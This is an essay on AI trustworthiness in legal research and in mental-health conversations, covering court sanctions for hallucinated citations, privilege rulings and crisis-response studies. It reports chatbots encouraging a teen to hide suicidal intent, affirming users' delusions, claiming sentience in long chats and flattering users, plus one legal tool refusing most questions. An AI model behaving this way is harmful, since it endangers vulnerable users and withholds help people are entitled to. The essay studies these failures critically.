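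The High Court heard the case because of suspected AI use, together with a second case in which AI use was certain. In the second, a client had found citations with public AI tools, and his solicitor relied on them without checking. Stephenson Harwood's *Law and error* reports that the court referred the solicitor to his regulator but didn't think his conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings.

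Charlotin's database listed 2,184 decisions on 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. It had listed 1,455 in mid-May. A decision qualifies if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. An allegation alone isn't enough, although Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved.

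The total includes entries that record only a warning, so it is not a count of punishments. It also cannot be used as an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contained no errors or contained errors that went unnoticed. Of the 1,492 American entries, Vaquill counted 885 involving people without a lawyer and 587 involving lawyers. Only 116 of the entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction.

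Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Invented citations may be the largest group partly because they are the easiest to prove. A judge who finds that a real case doesn't support a lawyer's argument may think the lawyer argued badly.

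### Tools built for lawyers

Legal publishers sell assistants that search a database of real law before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, which a law journal published in 2025. They wrote and registered more than 200 legal questions before the test, so that they couldn't choose questions to suit the results. They put the questions to LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products and GPT-4, and reviewed the answers by hand.

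An answer counted as hallucinated if it made a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported one. By this definition, the legal products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two legal products. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated less than Westlaw's tool but was much less helpful, because it refused to answer or failed to cite proper support on more than 60% of the questions.

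The examples include all three kinds of doubt. Westlaw's product described a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist. Lexis+ AI applied an abortion standard from *Casey*, a real case that the Supreme Court had overruled two years earlier. A link to *Casey* would still have worked, so a promise of linked citations gives little assurance. Magesh and colleagues think a real source that doesn't support the claim may be more harmful than an obvious fake, because a lawyer has to read it to discover the problem.

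Searching real law doesn't prevent these errors, because the passage that best matches a question may come from the wrong place or date. The model may also follow a general rule that was common in its training data instead of the exception it retrieved. For a novel question, there may be no document that contains the answer.

The study tested products from 2024, so its figures don't measure how often today's versions make mistakes. More recent evidence shows that the problem persists but doesn't give a comparable rate. Vaquill reports that in April 2026 an American appeals court, in a case involving a lawyer who had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, warned that tools from trusted suppliers still carry a risk of error. Hicks describes a newer test in which Harvey, a legal AI company, used real court records to assess briefs written by AI. Even the strongest models sometimes made mistakes that a program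 checking whether citations exist would miss, such as conceding points unnecessarily, dropping strong arguments from earlier filings, or relying on decisions that courts had set aside.

### What lawyers have to do

Lawyers' main duties, which predate AI, are to be competent, keep clients' information confidential and be honest with the court. In *Ayinde*, the High Court applied these duties to AI research. A lawyer who uses AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official databases of legislation and judgments, before using them to advise a client or argue a case. The duty to check also covers research that someone else did with AI, just as it covers a trainee's work. From their first day in practice, barristers must also be able to recognise the limits of their own competence, which is close to what Yona and colleagues ask of an AI assistant.

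The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 directs law firm managers to set clear policies on AI and makes the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new court rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The quoted wording doesn't require them to certify that the law is settled. Such a requirement would be odd, because lawyers may properly argue an unsettled point as long as they don't present it as settled.

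Confidentiality limits what lawyers may type into an AI assistant. Under official guidance, English judges should not enter information that is not already public into a public AI tool, and the High Court said the guidance was just as relevant to lawyers.

Candour is especially important after a mistake. Vaquill quotes two American appeals courts, one saying it would probably have imposed lighter penalties if the lawyers had been more open, and the other saying it might have. English courts can make careless lawyers pay the costs they caused or refer them to their regulator, and can begin contempt proceedings against lawyers who knowingly filed false material. In *Ayinde*, the High Court said a public reprimand alone would rarely be enough.

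### People without a lawyer

People who represent themselves have no regulator, but they can still lose their cases. In 2023 a court in Maine dismissed a complaint and ordered payment of legal fees after someone without a lawyer cited two invented cases, according to Charlotin. Keystone Law's *What Does Ayinde Tell Us About the Use of AI* describes a British ruling that people without lawyers shouldn't be punished for honestly misunderstanding what a case stands for, but may face sanctions for citing fabricated ones, whether or not AI produced them. That distinction seems reasonable, because a person without legal training can find out whether a case exists much more easily than what it means.

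Free tools help with that check. Free Law Project, the charity that published Hicks's article, runs an American service that finds a case from its citation. It also lets some AI assistants search its records directly.

Other people's professional duties offer some protection too. English solicitors must tell the court about any law they know of that is likely to affect the outcome. A tenant with no lawyer may therefore benefit from the honesty of his landlord's solicitor. But this helps him only if the dispute reaches court and the landlord has a solicitor. If he gives up a good claim because an assistant told him he had none, nobody will correct the mistake.

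### Whether the conversation stays private

People preparing for a lawsuit may tell an AI assistant things they want only their lawyer to know. American courts reached conflicting decisions in 2026 about whether an opponent can obtain those conversations.

Bradley Heppner, a company executive facing fraud charges, had used Anthropic's assistant Claude to write reports on his possible defence, which he later shared with his lawyers. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, held that attorney-client privilege didn't protect them. This privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Judge Rakoff gave three reasons why it didn't apply:

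- Claude isn't a lawyer, and recognised privileges depend on a trusting human relationship, such as one with a professional who owes the client duties.
- The conversations weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and to disclose them to third parties, including government authorities.
- Heppner wasn't seeking legal advice from Claude, which says that it can't give any. Rakoff thought this point was closer, and suggested that the answer might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude.

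The reports didn't become privileged when Heppner later shared them with his lawyers. He also lost privilege over anything his lawyers had told him that he then typed into Claude.

American law separately protects "work product", meaning material prepared for litigation. Rakoff held that this protection didn't cover the reports either, because Heppner had written them on his own initiative and they didn't reveal his lawyers' strategy.

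On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, a judge in Michigan took a different view of work product. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman representing herself had used ChatGPT to help draft her documents, and the defendants wanted everything about her use of AI. Paul Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* quotes the judge's remark that AI programs "are tools, not persons". Illinois Lawyer Now's *Point Counterpoint Does AI Use Waive Work Product Privilege* (2026) explains that, on his reasoning, people lose work product protection only by disclosing material to an opponent or in a way likely to put it in an opponent's hands, which typing it into ChatGPT doesn't do.

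These two cases might be compatible, since a woman who represents herself does the work a lawyer would otherwise do. But in June a Texas business court extended work-product protection to a company's dispute. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that the judge read the ChatGPT conversations privately and rejected the argument that a non-lawyer necessarily gives up the protection by sharing information with ChatGPT. According to Jones Walker, this was the first such ruling for an ordinary commercial party that had a lawyer.

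*AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (Curl and Kshirsagar, 2026) calls Rakoff's ruling flawed and argues that it threatens the access to legal services that AI can provide. The concern is fair, because people who can't afford a lawyer have the most reason to confide in an assistant. *Warner* protects some of them, but only for work they do with litigation in mind. A tenant who asks about his rights before he expects a dispute may not be protected. As long as courts disagree, an assistant should warn people, before they describe their case, that an opponent may be able to read the conversation.

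### May a tenant withhold rent?

Suppose a tenant's boiler has been broken for three weeks, and he asks an assistant whether he can stop paying rent until his landlord repairs it. The assistant should first ask where he lives. In some American states he may have a right to withhold rent under certain conditions. In England, stopping payment is risky because the landlord can try to evict him for the arrears.

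He says he lives in England, so the assistant might cite section 11 of the Landlord and Tenant Act 1985 to support the claim that he may stop paying rent. The section exists, and it requires most landlords of short lets to keep the heating in working order, but it doesn't say that a tenant may stop paying rent.

A better source is *Lee-Parker v Izzet*, a 1971 High Court case. It allows a tenant to pay for a repair that the landlord should have made and deduct the cost from the rent, but not to withhold all the rent until the landlord acts. An assistant could easily blur this difference in a one-line summary, and a tool that only looks up whether the case exists wouldn't catch the mistake.

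Even an accurate summary would leave some questions open. If the landlord sued for arrears, the tenant could ask the court to set compensation for the cold weeks against what he owed, but nobody can tell him in advance exactly how much a judge would allow. The rules on eviction in England also changed in May 2026, so older advice about the consequences of arrears may be wrong. The assistant should treat each claim differently:

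| Claim | Remaining doubt | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord must repair the boiler | Little, once the assistant has read section 11 and knows the type of tenancy | State it plainly and link to the section |
| The tenant may deduct the cost of a repair | Whether *Lee-Parker* covers his situation | Hedge, show the relevant passage, and tell him to give the landlord notice and get advice first |
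| The tenant may hold back rent as compensation | How much a judge would allow | Say that no figure is safe in advance and refer him to a housing adviser |
| The tenant may stop paying until the boiler works | Little, on these facts | Tell him not to |

The AI can still give him firm advice for tonight, which is to keep paying rent, report the fault in writing, and contact the council or a housing charity if the landlord does nothing. As with the appeal deadline, a mistake in one direction would do more harm than a mistake in the other. Withholding rent might get the boiler fixed sooner, but he could lose his home.

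A tester could ask the same question from several countries, then ask it again after giving the assistant an old web page that describes the eviction rules before May 2026. She could mention an invented case and ask the assistant to confirm it. To test loyalty, she could pose as an angry tenant who has already decided to stop paying rent, and see whether the assistant just agrees. Redress is harder to provide. A tenant who got careless advice from a solicitor could complain to a regulator or sue, but the assistant's terms of service may say that it doesn't give legal advice.

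### What professional duties can make up for

Courts are flagging more invented cases, even though lawyers' duties ought to work best against these because they are so easy to check. National Magazine reports that Canadian courts flagged fictitious citations in seven decisions in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 51 by mid-April 2026. It argues that every response so far has been aimed at the people using AI, and that none has slowed the trend. The threat of punishment hasn't made everyone check. The duties may still have helped, since many more people now use AI for legal work and the share of careless filings could have fallen while the number rose.

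When lawyers don't check their citations, judges have to. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *No precedent for this*, a Korean judge says that judges could once trust what was written in a brief but now have to confirm first that a precedent is real. Judges also make the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi federal court order that contained an invented case and made-up extracts from legislation after a law clerk used AI. In October 2026, an appeals court cancelled the injunction in the case and assigned the case to a different judge.

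Diligent lawyers can also catch sources that don't support the claim, but they have to read every one, which uses up some of the time that AI saved. An assistant that could estimate how reliable each citation is could show them where to read most closely. They would still have to read the rest, because citations it rates as reliable may be wrong too.

Checking citations doesn't reveal what the assistant left out. Every case in a brief may be real, relevant and still good law even though the assistant omitted the client's best argument. Only a lawyer who knows the subject and the client's case is likely to notice the omission, so a lawyer who turned to AI because the subject was unfamiliar may miss it.

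Professional duties can therefore make up for much of an assistant's poor self-knowledge when a competent lawyer uses it, though Karnatak and colleagues rightly insist that the lawyer's responsibility doesn't cancel the system's failure. Those duties do far less for the tenant, who has no professional checking the answer. His assistant's developer could at least have a program look up every case and statute before he sees it. That requires no self-knowledge from the model, so there is little excuse for showing him a case that doesn't exist. He still depends on the model's judgement for what the program can't look up, such as whether *Lee-Parker* covers a tenant who hasn't yet paid anyone to mend the boiler.

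## What trustworthy means for mental distress and private disclosures

A man might tell an AI system late at night that his wife died in March and the house is too quiet. No program can look up the right reply, and calibration hardly helps because he hasn't asked for a fact. It is also harder to tell what would serve his interests. He may want to hear that nobody else understands him, but a reply that comforts him tonight could make him less likely to ring his daughter tomorrow. Harm can build up over hundreds of messages that each look harmless. What he discloses could also hurt him if it reached his employer, an insurer or his family.

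An assistant still needs self-knowledge, which here means recognising the limits of its role and of what anyone can infer from text. Someone who writes "I can't do this any more" might be frustrated with probate forms or might be suicidal. The assistant has only the person's words to go on. Unlike a friend in the room, it can't see whether they have been drinking, and it can't visit them the next morning.

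### Responses to a crisis

In 2025 Moore and colleagues gave language models and commercial therapy chatbots statements that suggested suicidal thoughts, delusions and other symptoms. In one, a user mentioned losing a job and asked for a fact that could be useful in a suicide attempt. The researchers counted a response as inappropriate if it supplied the fact or went along with a delusion, such as a person's belief that he was already dead. Sixteen therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, and the therapy chatbots less than 60% of the time.

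McBain and colleagues, also in 2025, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had first rated how risky each question would be to answer. None of the chatbots directly answered the highest-risk questions, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the lowest-risk ones. But the chatbots didn't reliably distinguish between the intermediate levels of risk. This is a serious weakness because people in distress often hint at what they mean before they say it.

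The largest set of figures comes from OpenAI, which was assessing its own product. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of crisis and compared an updated GPT-5 with earlier models on difficult conversations. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the work, some by rating replies.

| OpenAI's own figures, October 2025 | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
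|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users who show possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Fall in undesired replies since GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Replies that met OpenAI's standard, previous GPT-5 (automatic grading) | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Replies that met OpenAI's standard, updated GPT-5 (automatic grading) | 92% | 91% | 97% |

ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users that summer, so 0.15% is about a million people a week. The suicide figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, and OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to measure.

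The improvements are probably real, but their size is uncertain. A 52% fall could be from 40 bad replies in 100 to 19, or from four to two. OpenAI also chose the conversations, wrote the standard and built the automatic grader. The clinicians agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of replies, so a score of 97% is better evidence that replies match OpenAI's standard than that they are right.

One of OpenAI's model replies shows how easily an assistant can overstep by guessing at a cause. A user writes that aircraft are targeting him, stealing his thoughts and inserting new ones. The reply tells him firmly and kindly that no aircraft can do this, which is true, but then suggests that stress may be overloading his brain. A belief that someone is inserting thoughts can be a symptom of psychosis, and nobody can tell from a few messages whether stress is the cause. The reply also suggests a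 mental health professional or a trusted friend as options, but it would have been better to leave the cause open and urge him to see a doctor soon.

### What happens over many messages

A single-message test can't detect an assistant that gradually starts to affirm a person's delusion. Au Yeung and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 16 scripted conversations of 12 messages each, in which a simulated user's delusion grew stronger. The models offered help or a warning in only about a third of the messages that called for one, and in 51 of the 128 conversations they offered neither. They performed worse when the user only hinted at the danger.

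Moore and colleagues followed this in 2026 by analysing more than 390,000 messages from the real conversations of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Declarations of romantic interest and chatbots' claims to be sentient were much more common in longer conversations. The study can't show how often this happens, since everyone in it had reported harm. It also can't show whether long conversations cause such messages or result from them. It does show that researchers need to examine whole conversation histories.

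OpenAI claims over 95% reliability for its October 2025 models in long conversations it chose for their difficulty. In 2026 it tested "safety summaries", meant to help ChatGPT recognise risk that becomes clear only over time. OpenAI reports that, in everyday chats, the summaries made no meaningful difference to users' preferences between replies. It calls the wider problem a difficult, long-term challenge. Summaries could help with someone like the widower, who might mention sleeplessness on Monday and giving away his wife's dog on Thursday, but they would also create another record of what he disclosed.

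### Chatbots built for therapy

Purpose-built chatbots have better evidence of benefit. In 2025 Heinz and colleagues published a trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot they had trained on therapy conversations written by experts. They randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to use it for four weeks or join a waiting list. Depression scores fell by 6.1 points on a 27-point scale among participants with depression who used Therabot, and by 2.6 among those who waited. Users also rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients typically rate their bond with a therapist.

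A waiting list is a weak comparison, because people who know they are getting help may improve for that reason alone. Staff also watched the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an unsuitable reply, such as medical advice. The trial is therefore evidence for a supervised service, and an assistant that talks to millions of people has no comparable supervision.

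Older chatbots that mostly followed scripts have also helped. In a 2017 trial with 70 students, using one called Woebot for two weeks reduced symptoms of depression more than an e-book did. A 2023 review by Li and colleagues found moderate improvements in depression and distress across 15 trials, but no significant improvement in general well-being. Someone who can't get a therapist for months might reasonably use such a tool if a person is available when it isn't enough.

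### The Raine case

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, and that it gave him information about methods and encouraged him to hide his intentions from his family. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that in the strict liability claim, the parents argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. For that claim, they wouldn't have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

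OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company argues he misused the product and broke terms that forbid asking for advice about self-harm. OpenAI says that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT and that he told the chatbot he had reached out to people who ignored him. It also says that the complaint quotes selectively from his conversations, whose full logs are under seal.

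According to Orlins, in *Objection*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. If both counts are accurate, the system detected the danger and repeatedly gave the standard advice, but neither changed the conversation enough to protect him. Better detection would not have fixed that, so a designer also has to decide what the assistant will do differently after the first referral fails.

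The case is at an early stage, and its allegations remain unproven. In February, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated it with 11 other suits against OpenAI and paused them all until a new judge took over. OpenAI had supported coordination, which the Raines opposed. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the new judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August.

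State governments have begun to make similar claims. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 in separate but coordinated actions (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in ways that encourage trust and can reinforce dangerous beliefs (Geo News, 2026, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*). If the cases go to trial, they may reveal what OpenAI knew about flattery and when.

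### Psychological competence

Accuracy tests miss much of what matters in these conversations, and so do tests that only look for forbidden content. Economides, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation*, propose to assess what an interaction does to the user. They call a system psychologically competent if it supports people's thinking, emotional understanding and decisions in ways that suit the person and the situation. They divide this into five domains, which a tester could apply to the widower's first message as follows:

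| Domain | Question about the reply |
|---|---|
| Context sensitivity | Does it take account of his recent loss and of his being alone at night? |
| Emotional responsiveness | Does its tone fit his grief, or is it stock reassurance? |
| Social cognition | Does its manner suggest an authority or closeness that it doesn't have? |
| Behavioural influence | Does it help him to reflect and leave the decisions to him? |
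| Developmental sensitivity | Would it change suitably if the writer were 15? |

Economides and colleagues give the example of someone who expresses hopelessness ambiguously. An ordinary test would check whether the system recognised distress and offered suitable resources. Economides and colleagues would also ask whether the reply preserved the person's sense of control, and whether it encouraged reflection or dependence. Two replies could pass the ordinary test but differ greatly on these points.

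They suggest three kinds of evidence: language models that grade replies, panels of people who rate a reply's likely effect instead of how much they like it, and psychological questionnaires that follow users over time. The questionnaires would be the most convincing, because the other two only predict an effect. The proposal has no data or pass marks yet, and people could disagree about what a good effect is. The definition includes supporting "emotional stability", but a grieving man may need to cry, and a test that rewarded calm could penalise a reply that let him do so.

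### What Illinois and California require

An Illinois law in force since August 2025 allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, and they may not let AI talk to clients therapeutically or make treatment decisions. They can use AI for scheduling and notes, and must review any treatment plan it drafts. Violators can be fined up to $10,000 per violation. The law exempts peer support, religious counselling and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy.

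The ban stops companies from selling an untested chatbot as a therapist. But a general-purpose assistant that never claims to be a therapist can probably keep talking to the widower. The ban may also keep a product like Therabot from people who would benefit.

A 2025 California law regulates "companion chatbots", which it defines by what they can do, whatever their makers call them. The definition covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. Operators must make clear that the user is talking to AI and have a protocol for referring suicidal users to a crisis service.

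In September 2026, California added Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine and publicly supported by OpenAI. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026), operators that admit children must assess the risks before release, maintain a crisis protocol, act on credible and imminent threats of suicide, and by default limit each child to one hour of use at a stretch and two hours a day. They must also commission independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026). In certain cases, they must tell parents that a child has threatened self-harm, according to Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

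Another default turns off the chatbot's memory between conversations, though some provisions differ from age 16. This should make it harder for a child to form an attachment to the chatbot, and it limits what the company keeps. But it could also hide a risk that only shows over several weeks. An operator might resolve this by keeping only a short record of warning signs, if the law allows it.

### Where disclosures go

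A therapist who repeated what the widower said could lose her licence. The main American health privacy law applies to doctors, hospitals and insurers, but generally not to a company that offers an AI assistant to the public. The privacy of what he tells an assistant therefore depends largely on the company's policy, consumer law and the courts.

OpenAI normally erases a deleted ChatGPT conversation within 30 days. But in May 2025 a federal court in the New York Times's copyright lawsuit ordered the company to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and the order lasted until September. In January 2026 a judge upheld another order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Removing names may not disguise someone who has described his wife's illness, his street and his job. A user's opponent in a lawsuit may also obtain his conversations,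 since courts disagree about whether legal privilege protects them.

Staff may read some conversations too. OpenAI said in August 2025 that human reviewers examine cases in which a user seems to be planning to hurt others, and may inform the police. It said it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. OpenAI may also use consumer conversations to train its models unless the user opts out, and deleting a conversation later doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

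In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission required BetterHelp, an online counselling service, to pay $7.8 million for sharing users' data with advertisers such as Facebook after promising to keep it private. A trustworthy assistant would exclude conversations about distress from advertising and training by default, and would explain in plain words who might read them. It should do so early, but not in its first reply to someone in danger.

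Deleting conversations quickly makes it harder to seek redress, because the conversations may be the evidence. The Raines could hardly have brought their case without Adam's. Letting users keep their own copies would partly solve this, but someone else in the house might find them.

### The widower's conversation

The widower's first message calls for listening. The assistant could say it is sorry about his wife and ask what the nights are like. Nothing he has said suggests danger, and he would take a list of crisis lines as a sign that the assistant hadn't understood.

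Then he writes, "I don't see the point of carrying on without her." Bereaved people often say this without thinking of suicide, but some are thinking of it. The assistant can't tell which is true of him, so it should ask, "Are you having thoughts of killing yourself?" None of the 13 studies that Dazzi and colleagues reviewed in 2014 found that asking about suicide significantly increased suicidal thoughts, a risk that designers may worry about.

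If he says no and explains that he only dreads the evenings, the assistant can go back to listening. It might ask who else misses her and whether his daughter knows how bad the nights are. It should stay alert, because he may not have told the truth.

If he says that he sometimes thinks about it, the assistant should ask whether he has a plan, whether he has the means nearby and whether he could act tonight. It should give him a crisis line for his country, such as 988 in the United States, and encourage him to ring his daughter even at this hour. It can also suggest putting distance between himself and anything he might use. If he says that he can't keep himself safe, it should tell him to ring the emergency number now, and it should keep the conversation open while he does.

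Alerting someone else without the user's consent is the hardest decision, because most alarms would be false. Suppose that 150 of every 100,000 users are at risk, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags about 1,134 people, of whom only 135, or 12%, are at risk. Sending the police to all of them would frighten nearly a thousand people who were in no danger. Suppose instead that the assistant first asks everyone flagged whether they are at risk, and 80% of those at risk say yes, along with 2% of the others. That leaves about 128 people, of whom 108, or 84%, are at risk. However, 27 people at risk would have said no, so the assistant can't treat a denial as proof of safety.

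It would be sensible to let an adult name a contact in advance, such as a daughter, and agree when the assistant may alert her. Without such an agreement, only an immediate danger to life seems to justify overriding the adult's wishes, and a trained person should make that decision.

The case for alerting someone is stronger when the user is a child. In October 2026 the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, sued OpenAI over his death. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their allegation that, 23 days before he died, he asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and that it alerted neither them nor the authorities. Most parents would want to know. But some children confide in a chatbot because they are afraid of someone at home, so the reviewer needs to be able to contact another adult or a child protection service instead.

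### When referral feels like abandonment

Critics of crisis protocols object that a quick referral can feel like being turned away. Someone who has finally disclosed a frightening thought and gets a telephone number in reply may decide not to mention it again. In a 2024 study by Siddals and colleagues, 19 people described using chatbots for their mental health. Many valued being able to talk without judgement, and some were upset when safety messages interrupted them.

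Switching models mid-conversation can have a similar effect. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would pass sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. Later that month, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the head of ChatGPT acknowledged "strong reactions" from users and explained that the system might switch models when a conversation became emotional. Users attached to the old model's manner may have felt that they were suddenly talking to a stranger.

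The objection is a good reason to change how assistants refer people, but not to stop referring them. The widower is less likely to feel dismissed if the assistant asks what he meant before giving him the number and keeps talking with him afterward. It could offer to help him work out what to say, or suggest texting if he can't face a call. It also has to tell him that it can't keep him safe. He might prefer endless sympathetic conversation tonight, and a company that measures success by use would benefit from it, but he could end up with no one who would notice if he stopped writing.

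Companies could test different wordings by showing them to users at random and asking those who consent whether they contacted anyone afterwards. This would be a better measure than how many users kept talking to the assistant.
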